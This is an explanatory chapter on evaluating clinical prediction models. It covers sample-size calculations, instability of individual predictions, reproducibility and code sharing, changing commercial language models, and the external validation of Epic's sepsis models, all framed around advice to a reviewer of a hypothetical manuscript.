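Researchers can decide in advance how precise they want a result to be and calculate how many patients that takes. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and that researchers should calculate the sample size for their own model and setting instead of relying on a rule of thumb. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* sets out the calculations, which aim for precise estimates of the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, the calibration slope, the AUROC and net benefit. The study needs the largest of the resulting sample sizes.

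The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin requires four times as many patients. Narrowing the invented manuscript's margin from 0.06 to 0.03 would require about 160 deaths among 4,000 test admissions.

Calibration is also hard to estimate precisely. The standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\pi)/O}$, where *O* is the number of observed outcomes and π the prevalence. If the network predicts exactly 40 deaths and 40 patients die, the ratio is 1, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.35. This apparently perfect result is compatible with predicted risks that are on average a third too high or a quarter too low.

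These calculations do not depend much on how researchers built the model. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, used simulations with several tree-based methods to check a formula for the precision of the AUROC. The formula worked even when the predictions violated its assumptions. For a true AUROC of 0.883 and an outcome that occurs in about 6% of patients, a standard error of 0.025 required 742 patients with 46 events, and a standard error of 0.010 required 4,632 patients with 287 events.

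Confidence intervals matter even with very large data sets, though researchers who have such data sometimes argue that they hardly do. An overall AUROC of 0.91 from 100,000 test admissions with 4,000 deaths would have a margin of only 0.006, which would affect few decisions. But a group that makes up 1% of those admissions would have about 40 deaths, and the margin for that group would be 0.06. If the admissions come from five hospitals, the study still has only five examples of how performance varies between hospitals.

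Christodoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that a huge test set can make a trivial difference between two models statistically significant. Researchers then have to argue that the difference is large enough to matter to patients. A large sample is also a poor reason to omit the confidence interval, since even a narrow one takes only a line to report.

### How many patients a model needs

The training set has to be large enough too, or the model will overfit. For decades, researchers used a rule of at least ten outcome events per predictor. Riley and colleagues replaced it with criteria that account for how common the outcome is and how well the predictors are likely to work. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of these criteria for regression: little overfitting, a small drop in overall fit between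 the training data and new data, and a precise estimate of the average risk.

The first is usually the most demanding. It uses a shrinkage factor *S*, the number by which researchers would have to multiply the model's coefficients to undo the overfitting. The usual target is 0.9, which corresponds to an expected calibration slope of about 0.9 in new patients. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* gives the formula as

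$$N=\frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-R^2_{CS}/S\right)}$$

where *p* is the number of parameters and $R^2_{CS}$ is the Cox–Snell *R*², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains. For a yes-or-no outcome this measure cannot reach 1. Its maximum is

$$R^2_{\max}=1-e^{\,2[\pi\ln\pi+(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)]}$$

Researchers who don't know how well a model will perform can assume that it will achieve 15% of the maximum. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a protocol for a study of depression, calls this default conservative.

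For a regression with 30 parameters and an outcome that affects 4% of people, the maximum Cox–Snell R² is 0.285, and 15% of that is 0.0428. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.0475, and ln(1 − 0.0475) = −0.0487, so the study needs 30 / (0.1 × 0.0487), or about 6,200 people. The table gives the unrounded results for all three criteria.

| Criterion | Usual target | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Little overfitting | Shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 6,158 |
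| Small drop in fit | At most 5% of the maximum *R*² | 2,043 |
| Precise average risk | Within 5 percentage points | 60 |

The last target is far too loose for a rare outcome, since a margin of 5 percentage points is larger than the 4% risk being estimated. A margin of 1 point would require about 1,480 people, still well below 6,158.

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed fit. If the model achieved 30% of the maximum instead of 15%, about 3,000 people would be enough. A reviewer should ask where an optimistic value came from, particularly if the authors chose it after seeing their results.

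The other easy way to get a small required sample size is to count too few parameters. Authors have to count every candidate they considered, including any they later dropped, because choosing among candidates is a form of fitting. A predictor with a curved term or several categories counts as more than one parameter. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary artery disease, correctly counted all 32 candidate parameters. It needed 1,756 participants and had 2,067.

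*Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, a study of lung cancer, started with 23 candidate predictors and 670 patients. It used the data to select five predictors and counted only those five in its sample size calculation. With the study's assumed *R*² of 0.15 and one parameter per predictor, the overfitting criterion requires 275 people for five predictors but 1,262 for all 23, so 670 patients were clearly too few for the full set of candidates, though enough for the five selected.

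The invented manuscript's 4,000 training admissions would support a regression with up to 19 parameters under the default assumption, or slightly fewer because some patients appear twice. The ten-predictor regression the reviewer requested as a comparator fits within this limit, provided not all ten predictors need curved terms.

The formula targets an average shrinkage factor of 0.9, so many studies that have exactly the calculated sample size will overfit more than this. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) proposes a sample size that gives an 80% chance of acceptable performance. That size is substantially larger than the formula's for models with fewer than ten predictors, but about the same for models with 10 to 30.

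### More flexible models

No comparable formula exists for neural networks. Entering the 11,301 parameters of a small network into the regression formula would give a required sample size of 2.3 million people, but this is not a serious estimate, because penalties and early stopping keep a network from using all its parameters freely. Researchers have relied on simulations and large data sets instead.

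In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, Silvey and Liu (2024) took samples of increasing size from 16 large data sets and recorded the sample size at which each algorithm came within 0.02 of the AUROC it reached on the full data.

| Method | Median sample size | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204 to 6,798 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250 to 140,499 |
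| XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) | 9,960 | 960 to 65,556 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824 to 180,835 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the flexible methods, because Silvey and Liu judged each method against its own best AUROC, and regression's was on average 0.028 lower than XGBoost's. Half of the data sets were artificial enlargements of smaller ones, and most settings were left at their defaults. Silvey and Liu assessed only the AUROC, not calibration. The data set closest to the invented manuscript has 17 predictors and an outcome frequency of 4.4%. On that data set, regression needed 2,243 people and the neural network needed 10,510, which is more than twice the number of admissions in the manuscript's training set.

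Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues examined how large a sample is needed to predict individual risks accurately. They simulated outcomes from two large data sets of heart patients and started from the sample size recommended for regression. In the first data set, boosting needed two to three times that size to reach the target accuracy, even when boosting had also generated the outcomes, which should have favoured it. Random forests missed the target with 12 times the recommended size. In the second data set, where the relationships were curved, boosting reached the target at the recommended size when it had also generated the outcomes. There were at most 17 predictors, all of them strong, which may have put random forests at a disadvantage.

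*Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a calculator for tree-based methods, built from 13 large health data sets. It estimates, for example, how many people are needed for a 90% chance of reaching 85% of the best possible AUROC. For one boosting method, this estimate was typically off by 25%, a smaller error than that of the rules of thumb. The target is lenient, however, since 85% of an AUROC of 0.80 is only 0.68.

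The evidence consistently shows that flexible methods usually need more data than regression, often several times more, but the multiple varies too much for a reviewer to demand a particular sample size. A reviewer can reasonably ask for a learning curve, which plots performance on held-out patients against the size of the training set. If the curve is still rising when all the training data are used, the model needed more data.

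Few machine-learning studies justify their sample size. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues cite a review in which only five of 62 did so. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, judged 84% of 152 cancer models from 2019 to be at high risk of bias, with small samples among the main reasons. The share at high risk was almost the same for regression models as for more flexible ones.

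### One patient's predicted risk

A doctor acts on one patient's predicted risk, which can be much less certain than the model's AUROC. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. They varied the modelling method, the definitions of predictors, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients. They repeated this with larger training sets generated artificially from real records.

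The first two rows of the table give the width of the range that contains 95% of a patient's predicted risks, averaged over the 100 patients. The last two rows give the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above 10%, a common threshold for these tumours.

| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Range, same method and hospital | 22 points | 4 points |
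| Range, everything varied | – | 39 points |
| Disagreement, same method and hospital | 6% | 1% |
| Disagreement, everything varied | 12% | 11% |

More data almost removed the uncertainty from the choice of training patients, but did little to reduce uncertainty from other sources. For one patient, the predictions covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. The average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so a reader could not have detected this variation from the usual results. The ranges would probably be narrower for an outcome rarer than malignancy, which was present in 37% of these tumours.

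*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) separated the effect of the random seed from that of the training patients by retraining each model 100 times. With 500 simulated training patients, predictions for people whose true risk was 40% to 50% varied as follows.

| Model | New training patients | New seed only |
|---|---|---|
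| Logistic regression | 26 points | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 39 points | 11 points |
| Network with two hidden layers | 49 points | 14 points |

Miller and Blume describe the two effects in networks as comparable, but here the seed accounts for a little over a quarter of the spread that new patients produce. Even so, a patient's predicted risk can change by 14 points for no medical reason, which is troubling. All the models performed similarly overall. The simulated outcomes came from a logistic regression, which gave regression an advantage, but the networks were also less stable on real data about deaths after a heart attack.

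A patient's predicted risk can vary between retrained models without changing the treatment decision. In the heart attack data, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, who were far above the treatment threshold of about 7% whichever network was used. Miller and Blume therefore also measure how often two retrained models put the same patient on opposite sides of the threshold. If 80 of 100 networks put a patient above the threshold and 20 put the patient below it, this happens in about 32% of the possible pairs.

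Miller and Blume want stability to be a main criterion for choosing between models that predict equally well. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can improve decisions across a population even if its individual risk estimates are unreliable, and that doctors should treat the prediction as one piece of information to discuss with the patient. These positions are compatible, because instability alone is a weak reason to reject a model with a clear net benefit but a good reason to prefer a regression that does just as well.

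The reviewer of the invented manuscript could ask the authors to retrain the network on 200 bootstrap samples of the training patients, with a new seed each time, and to plot the range of predictions for each test patient. The patients whose range crosses the hospital's 10% threshold matter most, because whether they get close monitoring depends on chance. The plot would still understate the uncertainty, since all 200 networks would share one hospital's records and one team's choices.

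## Whether others can repeat the study

So far, the invented manuscript's own authors have carried out every check on it. Another team could test the result in three ways, and researchers use the word "reproduce" for all three.

| | What the other team needs | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on the same data | The full code, the original data, the software versions and the random seeds | The published figure comes from that code and those data |
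| Rebuild the study from its description | The original data and a complete written account | The account is complete, and the result does not depend on a quirk of the authors' code |
| Look for the same result in new data | Other patients, and either the trained model or enough detail to train another | The result is not peculiar to the first data set |

In *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021) want studies to be reproducible in three ways. Technical reproducibility means that rerunning the code gives the same result, statistical reproducibility means that the result holds with new random seeds and resampled data, and conceptual reproducibility means that it holds in new data. Rebuilding a method from scratch takes a lot of work, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes it as highly understudied.

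Rerunning the code is the weakest of these tests. On the invented manuscript's 5,000 admissions, it would give an AUROC of 0.91 again, because the code would put the same patients in both the training and test sets. But once the code runs, a reviewer can change it to split by patient and see how the AUROC changes. A team that rebuilt the study from the text might find the leak by accident. If the paper mentioned only an "80/20 split", some people would split by patient out of habit, get a lower AUROC and ask why.

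The meaning of a failed attempt to repeat a study depends on whether it used the same data. A model may do worse at another hospital because the patients there are different. When the same code and data give a different answer, differences between patients can't explain it, and the random seed or the hardware can explain only small variations.

### How often authors share their code

In October 2026, researchers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and MIT published a review in *Nature Medicine* of about 4,000 studies of clinical prediction models, using AI to help assess the papers. According to Dana-Farber's summary, OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026), only 12% of the studies (about 480) shared code, and even that code was "rarely reproducible". The summary gives no figure for how rarely and does not define "reproducible",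 so the phrase could mean that the code failed to run or that it ran and gave different results.

Sharing varied widely by journal and country. The differences between journals hint that editorial policy matters, though journals also attract different kinds of study.

Two of the review's authors are also developing TRIPOD-Code, an extension of the TRIPOD guidelines for shared code. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (Pollard, Sounack and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that starts with a review of studies that used TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI. If the *Nature Medicine* paper is that review, it sampled studies by researchers who at least knew the guidelines, and other researchers may share code even less often. The protocol also lists what shared code often lacks, including an explanation of how it is organised, a list of the other software it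 needs, a licence, and any plan for keeping it available.

McDermott and colleagues read 511 papers from machine-learning conferences held between 2017 and 2019 and compared health papers with those from other areas. The table shows three of the four areas.

| | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| Used public data | 55% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
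| Reported the variance of results | 44% | 21% | 32% |
| Used more than one data set | 23% | 80% | 58% |

Health papers were behind on every measure except variance. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 23% as the share of papers with data from several institutions, but the audit counted data sets, and two data sets can come from one hospital.

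A newer audit, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026), covers 2018 to 2024. It searched 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning in health and 2,082 from PubMed for links to code and the names of public data sets. It estimates that 74% of papers used private data or did not share code. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code, and this hardly changed over the period, while sharing at the conferences increased. The 74% is probably somewhat too high, because when the team checked 30 papers by hand, half had used public data, but the automated search had found only a third.

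### Rebuilding a study from its text

Studies can be hard to reproduce even when their data are public. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to reconstruct the patient groups for 38 experiments in 28 published studies that predicted death, all based on the public MIMIC database. In half of the experiments, the reconstructed group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the paper reported 10,202 patients and the reconstruction had 21,969.

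Many papers left out basic rules, such as the shortest stay that counted, the age at which a patient became an adult, or what to do with readmissions. Some rules probably seemed too obvious to write down. Several studies of death within a year of discharge did not mention excluding patients who died in hospital, but seem to have done so. Other rules were ambiguous. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean those in the medical unit or those under the care of its doctors, and some patients were in one group but not the other.

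One of the closest matches was a study whose author had described the patients at length in a doctoral thesis. The original study had 10,066 patients and the reconstruction had 10,696. But the original study reported that 17% of patients died within 30 days of leaving intensive care, compared with about 6% in the reconstruction. A reviewer shouldn't take similar patient numbers as proof that two studies used the same patients.

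Johnson and colleagues did not contact the original authors, who could have settled many of these questions. They wanted to know whether the papers alone were enough to repeat the studies, and most were not. Only three of the 28 studies had open code. Some of the studies had also used an older version of the database with slightly different contents.

AI agents may soon greatly reduce the work this kind of check requires. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. The highest success rates were 41% for papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 27% for those without the trained model, and 15% for those without code. One agent achieved the first two rates but reproduced only 12% of the papers without code, and a different agent achieved the 15%.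 The three groups contain different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole gap. An agent's failure is also weak evidence against a paper, because failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed and the study did not test the most capable models of 2026.

Agents did better in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which tested whether they could rebuild social-science analyses without the original code. The strongest models matched more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors exactly after rounding, and over 80% of the best model's values fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. A medical journal could try this during review, but only if the agent had access to the patient data.

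### What each field asks for

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they leave out its checklist, which covers reproducibility among other things. It encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, submitted code should include the training and evaluation scripts and list the software they depend on, and authors have to explain why if it won't run as supplied. NAACL, a language-processing conference, also asked in its 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* for the computing equipment, the average running time, the number of parameters, and the tuning score that goes with each test score. Reviewers can use the tuning score to spot problems, because a test score well above it suggests luck or data leakage.

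Medical journals have traditionally focused more on what researchers decided before they saw the results. A protocol sets out the patients, outcome and analysis in advance, and registration makes a dated record of the study public. A participant flow shows how many people the researchers started with and how many they lost at each step. Collins, one of the leaders of TRIPOD+AI, says in the lecture *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) that protocols and registration are the norm for clinical trials but rare for prediction models.

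The lecture includes a good argument for changing this. Among 306,888 AUROC values from PubMed abstracts, more fall just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below, than chance would produce. Some researchers have probably tried different analyses until the score passed a round number, or published only the analyses whose scores did. The invented manuscript's 0.91 is just above 0.9, which doesn't prove that its authors did either, but is a reason to ask what other analyses they tried.

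Suppose they had predicted death within 7, 30 and 90 days and reported only the 30-day result because it was the best. The code for that analysis would run without errors and show no trace of the other two. A protocol naming 30 days in advance would rule this out. But a protocol cannot reveal that a script fails to do what the methods section describes, as the sepsis team found when they audited their own code.

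| Fault | Code, settings and computing details | Protocol, registration and participant flow |
|---|---|---|
| The script does not match the methods section | Catch it, if someone reads the code | Miss it |
| One patient is in both the training and test sets | Catch it, if someone can also check the data | Catch it only if the protocol specifies how to split |
| The authors report the best of several outcomes | Usually miss it, because abandoned scripts are gone | Catch it, if the plan came first |
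| The authors drop patients without mentioning it | Catch it only if the code starts from the raw records | Catch it, if the flow is complete |
| The result depends on one software version or seed | Catch it | Miss it |
| The patients are wrong for the intended use | Miss it | Expose it to a reader who knows the setting |

McDermott and colleagues doubt that preregistration as epidemiologists practise it would work for machine learning, because developing a model is exploratory and researchers use the same data set for many purposes. They suggest periodically changing the official test split or releasing new data. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* answers that a protocol can state which modelling choices are still open. This seems right, because researchers may not know in advance how many layers their network will have, but they can name the patients, the outcome,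 time zero, the main performance measure and the rule for using the test set. A bigger weakness of preregistration is that the records usually exist already, so nobody can verify that the researchers hadn't looked at them before registering.

Computer science goes further than medicine by expecting researchers to report what a rerun would require, including the hardware, and by giving people a reason to attempt one. NeurIPS made reproducibility studies an official track of its 2026 conference, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes failures to reproduce a result as well as confirmations. In medicine, *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* already advised readers in 2020 to check whether the code and the rest of the modelling pipeline were available. But authors can satisfy TRIPOD+AI by stating that their code is unavailable. The *BMJ* has required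 a statement on code sharing since May 2024. REFORMS already combines requirements from both fields, and TRIPOD-Code should bring more of computer science's requirements into medicine.

Salunkhe and colleagues could verify the released material for 687 NeurIPS papers from 2025, and at least 77% of these had public code, compared with 12% in the *Nature Medicine* review. The two teams used different methods, and NeurIPS authors seldom have to extract data from hospital records, so the checklist can't account for the whole difference.

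### Patient privacy and trade secrets

Authors who share nothing often cite patient privacy. This is a serious objection to sharing data, because someone may still be able to identify a patient with a rare disease and a known admission date after names are removed. It is a much weaker objection to sharing code. *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine* points out that code rarely contains private information, and suggests that authors mostly withhold it because sharing takes effort and brings little reward. Some also worry that people will find bugs, but reviewers want code shared so that bugs can be found.

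If the data have to stay private, there are several partial remedies:

- Sharing the trained model lets other hospitals test it on their own patients. It does not let anyone check how the authors trained it or arrived at 0.91. Models trained on clinical notes need extra care, because private details can end up in the model.
- Synthetic data, which imitate the real records, let a reviewer run the code from start to finish and see whether it works. They cannot confirm the published AUROC, and they often leave out rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatments.
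- A secure environment lets approved outsiders work with the real data under supervision. This is the only one of the three that allows a true rerun. MIMIC relies on a lighter arrangement, in which researchers take a course on research ethics and sign an agreement before they get access.

Even without any of these, the hospital could ask a statistician who had no part in the study to rerun the code and report the result. This would take a few days of someone's time, and the hospital would not have to release any data.

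Companies, by contrast, object to sharing code because it is worth money. Wu and colleagues cite a critique arguing that missing code and details made Google's work on a breast cancer detection model impossible to reproduce. The *PLOS ONE* collection did not accept intellectual property as a reason to withhold code. NeurIPS allows code to depend on commercial software if that software does not contain the algorithm the paper presents as its contribution.

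The NeurIPS rule would suit medical journals too. A company that claims to have invented a better method should disclose the method. If it claims only that its product predicts sepsis well, it could keep the code secret and let independent researchers test a fixed version on patients they choose. That test would give a hospital stronger evidence than rerunning the original analysis, but other scientists would be unable to build on the code.

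### Language models that change or disappear

Researchers who study a commercial language model usually do not have a copy of the model. They send questions to the company's computers and save the answers. The company can change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it, and after that nobody can rerun the study.

A chatbot might diagnose 80 of 100 written cases correctly in March, and 70 when another team tests the same product in September. The company may have updated the model, or the second team may have worded the prompt differently. The difference could also be chance, since these models can give different answers to the same question. Readers can narrow down the cause only if both teams report the exact version, the dates, the full prompts and the settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, and whether the model could search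 the web.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) is a good example of what to save. The study kept the requested model identifiers, the prompts, the supplied evidence and every output. It also recorded hashes, short codes calculated from the files so that any later change can be detected. Anyone can recalculate the paper's tables from these files without contacting the company that runs the model. The paper treats a new call to the live model as a replication attempt, because the model cannot be expected to return the same text.

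Saved answers let another team check the scoring, but not how the model would have handled a new case or a reworded prompt. A study can reduce this problem by including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, and by asking each question several times to show how much the answers vary. The records in this study were synthetic, so the authors could make the files public. With real patients, the prompts may contain private information, and researchers would need a secure environment for those too.

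### What to request for the invented manuscript

The authors probably cannot publish 5,000 hospital records. The reviewer can still ask for the following:

- the code that selects the 5,000 admissions from the hospital's records, and a participant flow with the number excluded at each step
- the training, tuning and evaluation scripts, with software versions, random seeds, equipment and running time
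- a list, under coded identifiers and open to inspection inside the hospital, of which patients were in which set
- every setting, outcome and time period the authors tried, including those they abandoned
- the trained network, with the definition and unit of each predictor
- a small synthetic data set in the same format as the real one
- a rerun inside the hospital by someone outside the team, with the AUROC that person obtained
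- the protocol and its date, or a statement that there was none

If the authors resist, the selection code is the item to insist on. Johnson and colleagues showed that a written description of that step can be badly inadequate, and researchers often share only the code for later steps.

The reviewer has asked for a new split by patient, a retrained network and two comparators. It is too late to register the original analysis, but the authors can post a dated plan for this new work before they start. The plan would stop them from choosing among the new results. They have already worked with all 5,000 admissions, though, so the test patients would still not be new to them.

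## Whether the result holds elsewhere and helps patients

Suppose the invented manuscript meets all the reviewer's requests, and the network still reaches an AUROC of 0.91 in new patients. That figure describes one hospital's past admissions. Another hospital needs to know whether the network would rank its patients equally well, and whether those patients would be better off if doctors saw the predictions.

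### Why performance changes

A model's performance depends on which patients it ranks. The network's AUROC would probably fall if a second hospital used it only on a ward for seriously ill patients, because that ward would have no healthy young people in for a day's observation, and almost any model can rank those patients at the bottom.

Equipment and recording habits differ too. Two laboratories' machines can give slightly different results for the same blood sample. A missing lactate result may mean at one hospital that the patient looked well, and at another that the laboratory closes at night. A network that learned at the first hospital to treat a missing result as a sign of low risk will underestimate the risk of patients who arrive at the second hospital at night.

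Treatment affects the outcome. If better intensive care halves the death rate among similar patients, the network may still rank them correctly, but its predicted risks will be twice as high as they should be. Recalibrating on local data can correct this, but it cannot fix errors caused by a change in what a predictor means.

The same differences can arise within one hospital over time, when it buys a new analyser or adopts a new drug. They can also arise between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% in its intensive care unit. The gap may exist partly because the departments had different numbers of patients, which also affects significance. Lactate was the only variable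 associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

An image model can score well by detecting where an image was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed signs of pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Labelling every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as clear would give an AUROC of 0.861.

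A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Networks could also identify the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

The team then selected training images to vary only the pneumonia rates at the two sites. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one site had ten times the rate of the other, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not. The researchers could not identify everything that revealed which hospital an image came from.

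Even with data from several hospitals, a model can raise its AUROC by identifying the hospital if the disease is much more common at some of them. A reviewer should ask for the AUROC within each hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help.

### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a regression model that gives each inpatient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

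Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the usual threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy largely to how sepsis was defined and timed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores generated after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan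 researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

Michigan was also a difficult place to test the model. In a later comparison, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

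### Counting only predictions made before treatment

An alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored each of 77,582 Michigan hospital stays by its highest prediction up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
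|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score and trigger an alert for a condition the doctor already suspected.

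An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, but doctors' orders may not explain the whole fall. An earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information about each patient with sepsis. It also leaves fewer scores for each of these patients, which tends to lower their highest score.

### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a version of its sepsis model that uses gradient boosting and lets hospitals tune it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each tuned it. The AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. When they counted just the predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell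 only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

False alarms remain common: with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts. At Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, which was too early for the model to give a reliable score.

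Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it develops in hospital. About 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for another explanation in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and got an AUROC of 0.89 with the same basic definition of sepsis. But 68% of those encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Emory and MetroHealth had shorter typical stays than the other two systems, so similar patients, who are easy to classify, may have raised their scores.

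The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. On the same encounters, it was 0.94 with a definition based on a Medicare quality measure and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in performance during the study, but it lasted less than six months.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston. It had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one when they counted one score per stay. When they counted every prediction, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true one rose to 24. They argue that using one score per stay overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours and have little time to reach a high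 score.

However, their AUROC of 0.62 is unusually low. Over similar time horizons, Dutta and colleagues reported a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84, and Wong and colleagues reported 0.75 to 0.85. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model could not raise its score by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. This method and the lack of local tuning probably explain some of the difference.

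The table sets Epic's figures beside the independent ones, using one score per stay.

| Version | Source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* | 0.63 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues, before sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
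| 2 | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Dutta and colleagues, three definitions | 0.85–0.94 |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 |

The second version is clearly better, and Epic's claims for it have held up. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

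### How much external validation a development paper owes

Many reviewers expect a paper that presents a new model to test it on outside data too. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) assessed whether each study's results generalise by checking for external data, which only three of the 22 studies had. The Epic case supports this expectation, because hundreds of hospitals had installed the first version of Epic's model before independent researchers reported how poorly it could perform.

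Moons and colleagues are more flexible in PROBAST+AI, which allows a low risk-of-bias rating without external validation if the development data set was large and the study was otherwise sound. A careful internal test on 100,000 patients may be more informative than an external test with only 40 deaths.

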